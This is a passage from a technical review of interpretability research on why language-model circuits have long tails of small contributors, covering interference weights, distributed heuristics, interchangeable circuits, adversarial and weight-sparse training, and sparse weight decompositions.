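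*Matryoshka attribution* rebuilt the toy model and ranked its weights with learned scores. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss (prediction error) than keeping all of them, so interference measurably hurts performance in this setting.

### A language model written out as 331 million weights

Turner, Wu and Batson, at Anthropic, looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization layers, so each path between two parts of the model is a fixed product of matrices. They used the 4,096 sparse features of a transcoder instead of neurons. A transcoder is a network trained to predict the MLP block's output from its input.

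They then multiplied the matrices to get a virtual weight for every pair of endpoints. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions.

| Connection | Number of pairs | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit, direct | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, direct | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
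| Input to feature, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Pair of inputs to attention score | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

Training can't set these 331 million weights independently. For example, only 2.1 million numbers, in the token vectors and output directions, determine all 16.8 million weights that connect tokens directly to logits.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

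Turner, Wu and Batson score a virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far the weight moves the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. It approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. The approximation uses the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the output distribution is to small changes in the logits. For a weight w that goes straight to one token's logit, it reduces to

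effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the target token. If the source is a token, s is 1 wherever that token is the current one and 0 elsewhere.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is ablated. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. For the same kind of weight,

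helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + t·s·w]

where t is 1 if the target token really comes next and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose w is 2 and the model gives the target a probability of 10 percent whenever the source is present. Ablating the weight lowers the loss by 0.09 nats when another token comes next, because some of the target's probability shifts to other tokens, and raises it by 1.91 nats when the target comes next. So the weight helps if the target follows the source more than about 4.5 percent of the time. If the model gave the target a probability of only 0.01 percent, a weight of the same size would have about 900 times less effect.

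### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

The training text includes some academic titles in capitals, and the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the "E" is "IN". The direct path from that token, the attention path and the MLP path all give their highest scores to wrong tokens ("Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"). The model predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly high.

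The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the second term of the helpfulness formula is always zero for this weight. The first term is negative for any positive weight, so this weight can only do harm. It does very little harm because other paths lower the score of "utions" and keep its probability small. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When all the weights from "IN" are ranked by effectiveness, "T" comes first and "E" second, and the top of the list consists of plausible upper-case continuations.

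Training presumably leaves the weight in place because changing it means moving the vector for "IN" or the output direction for "utions", which would disturb the other connections that depend on them.

The direct weights from "IN" roughly follow a bell curve, with a median about a third of the largest weight, but their effectiveness is roughly lognormal and spans ten orders of magnitude. The median effectiveness is 10,000 times below the maximum, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights. All these weights have the same source, so s can't explain the spread. Squaring the weights accounts for only about a factor of ten of the 10,000, so most of the spread must come from p. The tail is long here mainly because most tokens are very unlikely to follow "IN".

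A large weight can still be helpful, as with a feature that responds to Chinese text and has its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters. Another feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are on Arabic-script tokens. Ranking weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script ones down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

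### Removing the least effective weights

Turner, Wu and Batson removed virtual weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on held-out text. The intact model has a loss of 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly, so its weights together reduce the loss by 4.94 nats per token.

| Virtual weights kept | Added loss, nats | Share of the 4.94 nats lost |
|---|---|---|
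| 55% | 0.0001 | 0.003% |
| 30% | 0.011 | 0.2% |
| 15% | 0.070 | 1.4% |

Nearly half the virtual weights are therefore irrelevant on ordinary text, and another 40 percent add little. The percentages in the last column look small partly because uniform guessing is a weak baseline. With only 1 percent of the weights, about the number of parameters in the original model, the pruned model does much worse.

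To compare the two scores, they estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights have almost no effect on the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights are mixed. At the top, all the weights are helpful, and within each of the six kinds of connection, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A cutoff on effectiveness can therefore find the most important weights, but no cutoff cleanly separates interference from useful connections.

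### The helpful weights also have a long tail

Many weights outside the leading ones are helpful, whereas few would be if the tail consisted mostly of interference. Of the 7,765 randomly sampled weights, 47.6 percent are helpful on average, and the share is still tens of percent when only statistically significant effects are counted. Another 12.7 percent have no effect at all, and the remaining 40 percent or so have a negative mean effect.

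Harmful weights are almost as common as helpful ones, but their total effect is much smaller. In the sample, positive helpfulness adds up to 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats and negative helpfulness to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of about 13. Scaled up to all 331 million weights, this would be about 6 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. These totals are rough because they assume that effects add, and random error in near-zero estimates inflates both.

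About 8 million virtual weights (2.43 percent) supply 90 percent of the positive helpfulness, and about 45 million (13.6 percent) supply 99 percent. The 37 million weights in between all improve the model's predictions on average, so a perfect filter for interference would keep them. In this model, interference helps explain why so many connections do nothing useful, but it doesn't explain why the last 10 percent of the useful effect is spread over so many weights.

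Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that the basis, meaning the units that the weights connect, limits sparsity more than the filter does. Ranking by effectiveness can already discard weights until roughly the helpful share remains, so a better score could improve little on it. They suspect that the same model would need fewer connections in other units. In a hypothetical case where any of 1,000 word-ending tokens can precede any of 2,000 word-starting tokens, this rule takes 2 million token-to-token connections, all of them helpful, but only 3,000 connections through a single feature for "a word has just ended".

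The argument against better filters is well supported, because it rests on direct measurements of helpfulness. The case for better units is weaker, since the experiment didn't test any. A model whose computation is spread out in every set of units would give the same results.

### Overlap that improves predictions

Some of the helpful weights may result from shared space. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. The networks gave related words overlapping directions, so "December" in a passage raises the readout for "Christmas". This cross-talk is useful because the two words often occur together. In its 2023 note, Anthropic had suggested that overlap between weights could help but that overlap between features always seemed harmful.

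Prieto and colleagues found more of this useful overlap when the network had few dimensions or was trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Turner, Wu and Batson trained without weight decay, so their model may contain less of this overlap than models trained with it, as is usual. A small effect that comes from overlap is therefore not necessarily noise, and the only way to tell is to measure how it changes the loss.

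### How interference could lengthen a faithfulness curve

A connection that is useless on average across all kinds of text can still count toward faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns a single behavior and requires a circuit to match even the model's errors.

Suppose a model's logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Useful connections supply 3.7, and thousands of chance overlaps add 0.3. A circuit with every useful connection and no others has a faithfulness of 0.925. To reach 0.95, it must also reproduce a third of the chance contribution, which could take a thousand or more extra connections. If the overlaps instead subtracted 0.3 from a useful total of 4.3, the same kind of circuit would have a faithfulness of 1.075 and would need the interference to bring its output down to the model's.

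Oskin found that contributions nearly cancel even for random words, which also fits chance overlap. If the 46,080 contributions in his baseline were independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero, and their absolute values still added up to 41 times the measured net, their sum would typically be about a quarter of that net. Interference could therefore be large enough to affect the last 10 percent of a behavior, though training probably offsets any interference that recurs often.

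This doesn't show how much of the tail in GPT-2 small is interference. An edge between two attention heads combines the virtual weights between all the features that one head writes and the other reads. A low-ranked edge can therefore contain both useful connections and interference, and Turner, Wu and Batson's percentages don't apply to edges.

### Larger models

There is good evidence that large models have the overlap that interference requires. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between the output directions of different tokens falls roughly in proportion to 1/width, where width is the dimension of the residual stream. By that rule, the typical overlap is about 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.011 at a width of 8,192.

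Any one pair of features should therefore interfere less in a wider model, but the total interference may not shrink. Interference from k active features with random signs has a typical size of √(k/m), which stays the same if k grows in proportion to the width m. Liu and colleagues also measured overlap only in the output layer. As the "utions" example shows, a large virtual weight can have very little effect on the output.

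There is less evidence from production models. Anthropic researchers found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. These weights look like interference, but the researchers did not measure their effect on the loss.

Depth could change the result in either direction. In a one-layer model, cross-talk has few chances to be corrected before it reaches the logits. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical constructions in which ReLU layers correct errors between steps of a computation. If large models learn something similar, interference may make up less of their tail than it does in a one-layer model, but it may make up more if errors accumulate from layer to layer. The amount of training could also matter, since the one-layer model was trained on only about 98 million tokens and its loss was still falling when training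 stopped.

Measuring helpfulness for every connection in a large model is impractical, because a dictionary of 10 million features has 10¹⁴ possible pairs. Olah and colleagues think measuring it should be feasible for small numbers of weights in real models. A random sample of several thousand connections, like the one from the one-layer model, would be enough for a first estimate of how many small connections in a large model help, harm or do nothing.

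## The view that the tail is real computation spread over many small mechanisms

In the one-layer model, nearly half of the sampled connections improved the model's predictions, most of them by very little. The fourth account of the tail holds that small effects like these are useful. On this view, a model contains a huge number of mechanisms that each help a little on the prompts they apply to, and thousands of these contributions add up to the last few percent of a behavior.

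### A model as a mass of circuits

Nanda pictures a model as a huge number of circuits, many of which run on any given input. Some are common, such as the one that puts a capital letter after a full stop, but many are rare. GPT-2 small has neurons for particular tokens in the terms and conditions of Etsy, an online marketplace. On an IOI prompt, the model probably also uses circuits that join the pieces of a long name, track how common each name is, and favor any name that has already appeared.

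Matched prompts cancel the effects of most small mechanisms, so a mechanism shows up in the tail only if it responds to the detail that differs between the prompts. Suppose a circuit raises each name's logit in proportion to how often the name has occurred. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, it would raise the repeated name most, which is the wrong answer, so it would have a negative score in the ranking.

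Training may also lead models to spread work across components. Nanda believes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so penalizes relying on a single head. Most newer models don't use dropout. Nanda reports only anecdotal evidence that these models still have redundant parts, though fewer.

### Forty weak rules

A toy example shows how real mechanisms can be undetectable individually. A model has forty rules, each of which applies to half of all prompts and adds 0.1 to the logit of the right answer. Every prompt triggers exactly twenty rules, which add 2.0 in total. Without them, a wrong answer would lead by 1.05, so in the intact model the right answer leads by 0.95.

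Removing one rule lowers the lead to 0.85 on half the prompts and changes no answers. Removing all forty makes every answer wrong.

| Rules kept | Average faithfulness | Prompts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 39 | 97.5% | 100% |
| Any 31 | 77.5% | 100% |
| A random 20 | 50% | 38% on average |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Any 31 rules are enough to answer every prompt correctly. There are about 273 million such sets, and no rule belongs to all of them, so the rules are largely interchangeable when the test is accuracy. Matching the logit difference with 95 percent faithfulness takes 38 rules, which makes nearly all of them necessary by that test.

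### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

The best-documented real case is arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama-3-8B, the later MLP blocks produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons in these blocks one at a time and found that about 200 per layer, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, that is about 3,200 neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations.

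An automatic test matched 91 percent of these neurons to simple rules about the numbers, such as whether the first one is even or whether the result falls in a certain range. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of 158, but also those of 157 and 159. Only the combined effect of many such neurons singles out 158. The paper calls this mechanism a bag of heuristics.

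When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the prompts that rule covers fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 percent. Other rules still supported the right answer. Removing neurons from several rules that apply to the same prompt reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from rules that don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

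The model's mistakes also fit this account. Prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than prompts it got right, but the total support from these neurons for the right answer was slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong.

This is good evidence that thousands of weak mechanisms can together produce a behavior. It is weaker evidence about the tail, because these neurons are the top 1.5 percent by effect and the experiments don't show what the other 98.5 percent do. The faithfulness measure is also lenient. It compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even when a wrong number has the highest logit.

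There may also be far fewer mechanisms than neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that many of the heuristics are fragments of circuits that each handle one digit. For example, a neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 4 after division by 5 is responding to results that end in 4 or 9. The evidence is a small qualitative look at individual neurons. Nanda raises the same difficulty about capital letters after full stops, which a model could produce with one circuit or with 26, one for each letter.

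### The Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make a more general claim. Their Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis holds that for any given task, a language model contains several circuits that work equally well and have few edges in common. Their argument for it has four premises:

1. Removing an edge deletes its term from the residual stream. The argument leaves out the normalization steps, which would make the terms depend on one another.
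2. The model is locally linear. Each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on a given prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects, plus a small error.
3. The model's answer has a decision margin, meaning that it leads every other answer by at least γ on every prompt. If no logit changes by as much as γ/2, the answer stays the same.
4. There are far more sets of edges than there are distinguishable totals, so many sets must have nearly the same total.

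The last premise rests on a counting argument. Choosing s edges out of E can be done in C(E, s) ways. If no edge changes a logit by more than B, each total lies between −sB and sB. Dividing that range into cells of width δ gives at most

(2sB/δ + 1)^D

cells, rounding up, where D is the number of prompts times the number of logits that matter. If there are more sets than cells, two sets must share a cell, and their totals then differ by at most δ.

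The proof is less general than it looks. Local linearity is doubtful when 96 percent of a model's edges are removed, because removing some components strongly changes how others behave. Two sets in the same cell also match each other but not necessarily the full model, so both could give the wrong answer. To rule this out, the proof assumes that the pruned model's logits stay close to the full model's, which is much of what it needs to show.

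Guaranteeing low overlap requires even more sets per cell, because the sets in one cell could be near copies of one another. The proof's condition holds for only about eleven prompts when circuits in GPT-2 small have 1,200 edges and overlap by at most 4.1 percent, and the logit difference on each prompt is sorted into just ten cells. Such circuits may exist for many more prompts, but the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

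### How much the circuits overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for circuits by training an on-off switch for every edge, with zeros in place of the removed edges. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name on every prompt.

| IOI circuits compared | Shared | Overlap (Jaccard index) |
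|---|---|---|
| Two, with the penalty | 96 edges | 4.1% |
| Two, without the penalty | not reported | 18.5% |
| Twenty, with the penalty | 11 edges | 0.15% |
| Twenty, without the penalty | 20 edges | 0.30% |

With the penalty, the overlap between pairs of circuits for eight other task sets ranged from 5.1 to 11.0 percent. The circuits differ mainly in their connections. The two IOI circuits share 64 percent of their heads and MLP blocks, partly because each uses about 70 percent of those in the model.

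These results suggest a small common core and many interchangeable edges. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, half as many as the pair in the table, and twenty random ones would almost certainly share none. A circuit of only the 11 edges common to all twenty gives the right name more than 90 percent of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly found that edges outside a shared core largely substitute for one another.

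Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even the core isn't necessary. Three of its edges, which run from the input through the first MLP block and head L10H7 to the output, alone reach 86.7 percent accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, while removing any two lowers it to about 31 percent. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but they found good circuits for each of the two name orders.

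However, the three-edge circuit probably doesn't work the way the intact model does. L10H7 is one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, so it lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The three edges supply only its value input, so nothing guides its attention and it attends equally to every token. It then lowers the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. A search that rewards only the right answer can find shortcuts like this one, so the number of circuits it finds may overstate how many mechanisms the model normally uses.

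The circuits also cannot replace one another. Removing the edges of one IOI circuit lowers accuracy to about 46 percent, close to chance, even though nearly all the edges of the other circuit remain. The shared core may explain this, and so may edges that work against the correct answer. If effects added exactly and two separate circuits each supplied the full logit difference, the rest of the model would have to contribute an equal amount against the answer. Removing either circuit would then leave a logit difference of zero.

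Overlap also depends on how closely a circuit has to match the model. Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the IOI search with another method, Edge Pruning. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6.4 percent when circuits only had to get the task right, and 34 percent when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. In the toy example, too, many sets of 31 rules give the right answers, but sets that match the logit difference have to share most of their rules.

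If tail components are interchangeable in this way, their combined effect matters but no individual component does. A ranked list of them would be mostly arbitrary, and two careful searches could return different lists without either being wrong.

### Heads that matter only in some combinations

Attention heads show a similar pattern. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every head in four Llama 3 models a gate between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and trained the gates to make the model predict the right text. They then trained the gates further, once with slight pressure toward 0 and once with slight pressure toward 1. A head is facilitating if its gate stays high under pressure toward 0, interfering if its gate stays low under pressure toward 1, and irrelevant otherwise.

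Nam and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds on mathematics, commonsense and syntax tasks. Overall, 84 percent of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but few were in all ten. On syntax, 68 to 73 percent of heads, depending on the model, were facilitating in at least one run, but 0.7 to 1.5 percent were in every run. They conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

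The 84 percent figure is high partly because ten runs give every head ten chances to be marked as facilitating. A typical run on syntax marks about 26 percent of heads. If each run marked that share at random, about 95 percent of heads would be marked at least once and almost none in all ten runs, so the runs agree more than chance would predict. They agree most on mathematics, where 18 to 38 percent of heads were facilitating in all ten runs, so heads are less interchangeable for some behaviors than for others.

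Heads that seem specialized can also matter little. Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from a verb to its subject in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*. After "The flower by the bed is", for example, "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. They scored the model's preference from 0 (it treats the bed as the subject) to 1 (it treats the flower as the subject). Forcing all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favored the true subject.

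They also compared this intervention with the same one on random sets of four heads. The random heads had the larger effect in 12.3 percent of simulations when the measure was the choice between the two words, and in 3.5 percent when it was the whole next-word distribution. Only the second result meets the paper's 5 percent threshold for a special role.

Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also be available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training. The experiment doesn't show whether the other routes are many and weak or few and strong. It also provides little evidence about heads with large measured effects, because earlier researchers had chosen these four based on where they attend.

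### Telling a joint effect from general damage

The main objection to this view is that removing many components at once can break a behavior even if none of them contributes to it. A large removal gives later layers inputs unlike any in training, which may hurt performance on almost any task. So if a behavior collapses when a thousand small components are removed, that is not enough to show that those components were computing it.

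One control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen components. Another is to test unrelated tasks, since general damage to the model should also hurt performance on those. Researchers should also measure the effect on prompts they did not use to choose the components, since the selection can reflect chance features of the original prompts.

Arithmetic does well on the first two. Nikankin and colleagues used equally sized sets of other arithmetic neurons for comparison, a stricter control than random neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that in earlier work, removing arithmetic neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

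In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied all three controls to six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10 percent of components by EAP-IG score. A task's circuit was the set of components selected on at least half of its prompts. They then removed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

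Circuits of heads and MLP blocks passed the random-set control but failed the unrelated-task control. Removing a circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random set with the same mix of heads and blocks, and the difference averaged 56 percent of the model's original accuracy. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing the circuits of the other tasks. The circuits mostly contained the same MLP blocks, which seem to be necessary for almost everything. With only the random-set control, these blocks would have looked like part of each task's own mechanism.

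Circuits of individual neurons were much more task-specific, with a gap of 29.4 points between a task's own circuit and the others. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B gave a similar result. Both results support the idea that small units are specialized.

The neurons also varied greatly from prompt to prompt. A median of only 3.9 percent of the neurons selected for a prompt belonged to its task's circuit. The rest could be mechanisms that apply to only some prompts, like the template-specific circuits for verb agreement, or scoring errors. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 features common to most prompts left accuracy at 100 percent. Removing each prompt's own top 10 percent of features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. But that removes 1,000 to 3,000 features, so some of the drop may be general damage to the model.

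Lower-ranked neurons appear to be less specific. When Li and Subramani selected the top 30 percent of neurons on each prompt instead of the top 10 percent, the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. With RelP scores, it fell from 26.8 to 14.8. Larger circuits seem to add neurons that serve many tasks or whose removal does general damage.

A ceiling on the damage could produce the same decline. Once removing a task's own circuit reduces accuracy to chance, removing a larger one can't lower it further, but removing larger circuits for other tasks still can, which narrows the difference. Researchers could avoid this problem by keeping the top 10 percent of neurons and removing only the next 20 percent.

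## Whether retraining or a change of units shortens the tail

Removing many small components from a finished model can cause general damage, which makes the tail hard to test directly. Researchers can instead compare models that learned the same behavior in different ways, or divide one model into different units. If a retrained model keeps the behavior with a much shorter tail, the long tail wasn't necessary for that behavior. If the tail shrinks when only the units change, the old units had split one mechanism into many pieces.

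### Adversarial training

Elimadi started from the released GPT-2 small and trained seven copies on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy received ordinary training and is the control model discussed earlier. The other six received adversarial training, in which an attack searches in ten steps for small changes to the token vectors that raise the model's loss. Their training minimized

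(1 − α) × loss on clean text + α × loss under attack

with α set to 0.2 or 0.5. The attack could change a token vector by at most 5, 7.5 or 10 percent of the average vector length.

All seven models still give the right name on 99.4 to 99.6 percent of IOI prompts. The main comparison uses the most resistant model, whose loss rises by 0.36 nats under attack, compared with 1.64 for the control.

| Faithfulness on IOI | Edges, control | Edges, adversarially trained |
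|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 95 percent, the adversarially trained model needs an eighth as many edges as the other model, but a study that stopped at 85 percent would have found no difference between them.

The result holds across attack strengths. All six adversarially trained models reach 90 percent with 1,000 or 2,000 edges, and 95 percent with 2,000. Two of them failed a check of their resistance to strong attacks but show the same pattern. On a second body of web text, adversarial training reduced the number of edges needed from 4,000 to 1,000 at 90 percent and from 8,000 to 2,000 at 95 percent.

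The eightfold reduction in edges holds only if we take the smallest size at which faithfulness passes 95 percent. In the main adversarially trained model, faithfulness is 97 percent at 2,000 edges, drops to 92 percent at 4,000 and rises to 98 percent at 8,000. If faithfulness has to stay above 95 percent at all larger tested sizes, this model needs 8,000 edges and the control needs 16,000. These are adjacent tested sizes, so the true difference could be small. The reduction at 90 percent is more reliable, because the adversarially trained model stays above that level from 1,000 edges on.

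The training also reduced the number of SAE features active on IOI prompts from 1,612 to 1,196, and the number that account for 90 percent of the attribution from 343 to 276. The latter group went from 21 to 23 percent of the active features, so the attribution is spread over fewer features but is no more concentrated among them.

This fits the interference account, since Elimadi cites earlier work in which adversarial training reduced superposition by making models represent fewer features. The counting rule alone can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both models.

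Measurement error remains a possible explanation. EAP-IG takes gradients at blends of the clean and corrupted token vectors, and adversarial training penalizes models whose loss changes sharply when those vectors change a little. Gradients may therefore predict patching effects better in the adversarially trained models. A better ranking of edges would make the faithfulness curve rise sooner even if the mechanism were just as spread out. Patching a sample of edges exactly in both models could test this.

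The result also doesn't show that the control's tail was useless. IOI accuracy is so close to its ceiling that a model could lose many helpful mechanisms without making more mistakes, as in the toy model with forty rules. On Greater-Than, where such losses are easier to detect, the score dropped from 0.67 to 0.44. The adversarially trained model needs only 2,000 edges for 95 percent faithfulness on that task, compared with 8,000 for the control, but it also performs the task worse.

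IOI is therefore the only task on which the models perform equally well, and all of them are versions of GPT-2 small. Elimadi ran each circuit search once, on 200 prompts, and did not measure how much edge counts vary between repeated runs of ordinary training. The retrained model may also perform IOI differently from the original. Its shorter tail is evidence that a model can do IOI at this accuracy without a long tail, but does not show that the original GPT-2 small makes no use of its long tail.

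### Training with very few weights

A more drastic approach is to train a model with few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

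The team wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they used a search that learned which nodes to keep and froze the rest at their average values. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. They were looking for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

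Circuits in the sparse models have about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same overall prediction loss. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

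The ratio of about sixteen holds at any target loss, so requiring a more accurate circuit multiplies the number of edges by roughly the same factor in both kinds of model. Sparse training therefore seems to shorten the whole list without changing its shape much. Adversarial training left the count at 85 percent unchanged and shortened only the later part.

Some small contributors also remain in the sparse models. The explanation of how one model closes nested lists covers six channels but omits 59 other channels and neurons. The researchers removed some apparently redundant nodes by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

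For a fixed total number of parameters, models with fewer nonzero weights predict text less well. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match a dense one, and the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. One would expect this gap between sparse and dense models if many small weights in dense models are useful, though some of it comes from training methods and hardware that suit dense models better.

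The weights that remain nonzero in a sparse model seem easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of them have an interpretable role on their own, far more than in dense models.

### How pruning can make a circuit look too small

A small circuit is good evidence of a small mechanism only if the intact model works the same way, which pruning does not guarantee. In weight-sparse models trained on simple English stories, a circuit of about 10 nodes was enough to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. In a nonsense version of the task, the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a pattern the model had no reason to learn. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy.

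Pruned circuits can also follow a different rule from the intact model's. In "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged her", the pronoun should match the first name. If every prompt used for pruning contains one male and one female name, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many pruning runs found circuits that did this, and those circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. The intact model gave it 81 percent on average.

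One reason these circuits are so small is the model's last rescaling step, which divides the final vector by its size. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.04 toward the right answer, for a total of 4, and the final vector has size 40. A circuit that keeps 10 of these nodes adds only 0.4. But if deleting everything else shrinks the vector to size 4, the logits are the same, and the circuit looks complete even though it has only a tenth of the support. When the divisor is kept at its value in the intact model, pruning finds much larger circuits. The OpenAI procedure also fits a new scale and offset to the circuit's logits after pruning, which can compensate for missing support.

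The search can also choose deletions whose errors cancel. Suppose the kept nodes contribute 3.0 to the logit difference, one deleted group contributes 2.5, and another contributes −2.5. The circuit then has exactly the same logit difference as the intact model. But deleting only the first group would lower the difference to 0.5, and deleting only the second would raise it to 5.5, so both groups matter. With thousands of nodes, many combinations nearly cancel, and a search that rewards small, accurate circuits will tend to find them. A stricter test is to delete the supposedly irrelevant nodes in many different combinations, including ones chosen to do as much damage as possible.

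These problems don't refute the sixteenfold difference. The story-trained models also had smaller circuits than a dense model on the pronoun and simplified IOI tasks, though the advantage was less consistent on choosing between a period and a question mark. Pruning in those models mostly replaced deleted nodes with zeros, whereas the OpenAI team used averages. On the pronoun task, using averages gave circuits of about 100 nodes instead of 10. The OpenAI team also confirmed that deleting a circuit severely damages performance on its task, which shows that the kept nodes are necessary but not that the circuit includes everything the model uses. It is still unclear how much of the advantage would survive the stricter test.

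### Rewriting a matrix in sparse units

Any retrained model may compute differently from the original, whereas a change of units keeps the original weights, or a close approximation to them, and divides them into different parts.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from a limited set of inputs and writes to a limited set of outputs. The method fits A and B to a small sample of the model's activations and needs no separate replacement network.

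They first applied it to one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. On all four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, these units reached a given level of performance with fewer edges than transcoder features did. An edge here is a nonzero number in a selected unit. The same trend appeared when they replaced one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters.

As a control, Yan and colleagues also factored the GPT-2 matrix in two ways that reproduce it exactly but leave the units dense. Both needed more edges than the sparse version, so new units alone aren't enough. However, counting edges favors sparse units. A dense unit in this matrix has 3,840 edges (3,072 for reading and 768 for writing), so a dense circuit can have far more edges without having more units. The experiment shows that a circuit's connections can be sparser, but not that it has fewer mechanisms.

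For comparison, they trained a weight-sparse GPT-2 small from scratch. Removing its supposed IOI circuit barely lowered the IOI score or even raised it. This may not be further evidence against circuits in sparse models, because the model may never have learned the task. It was trained on 2.9 billion tokens, and an ordinary GPT-2 small that Elimadi trained from scratch on 9.9 billion chose the right name only 55.4 percent of the time, close to chance.

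### One pair of subcomponents across several heads

Attention heads are a natural place to look for mechanisms that the usual units split up. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a project led from the company Goodfire, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u(c) v(c)ᵀ

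Each subcomponent measures how strongly the incoming activation points along the direction v(c) and writes a proportional amount along u(c). A subcomponent of an attention matrix can span all the heads in its layer.

An auxiliary network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token. Training pushes these estimates toward zero, but also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when unimportant subcomponents are removed, wholly or partly, in random or deliberately damaging combinations. This discourages the cancellation described above, because two subcomponents that can be removed together but not separately should both count as important. About 10,000 subcomponents are in use across the model, and an average of 205 matter at each token.

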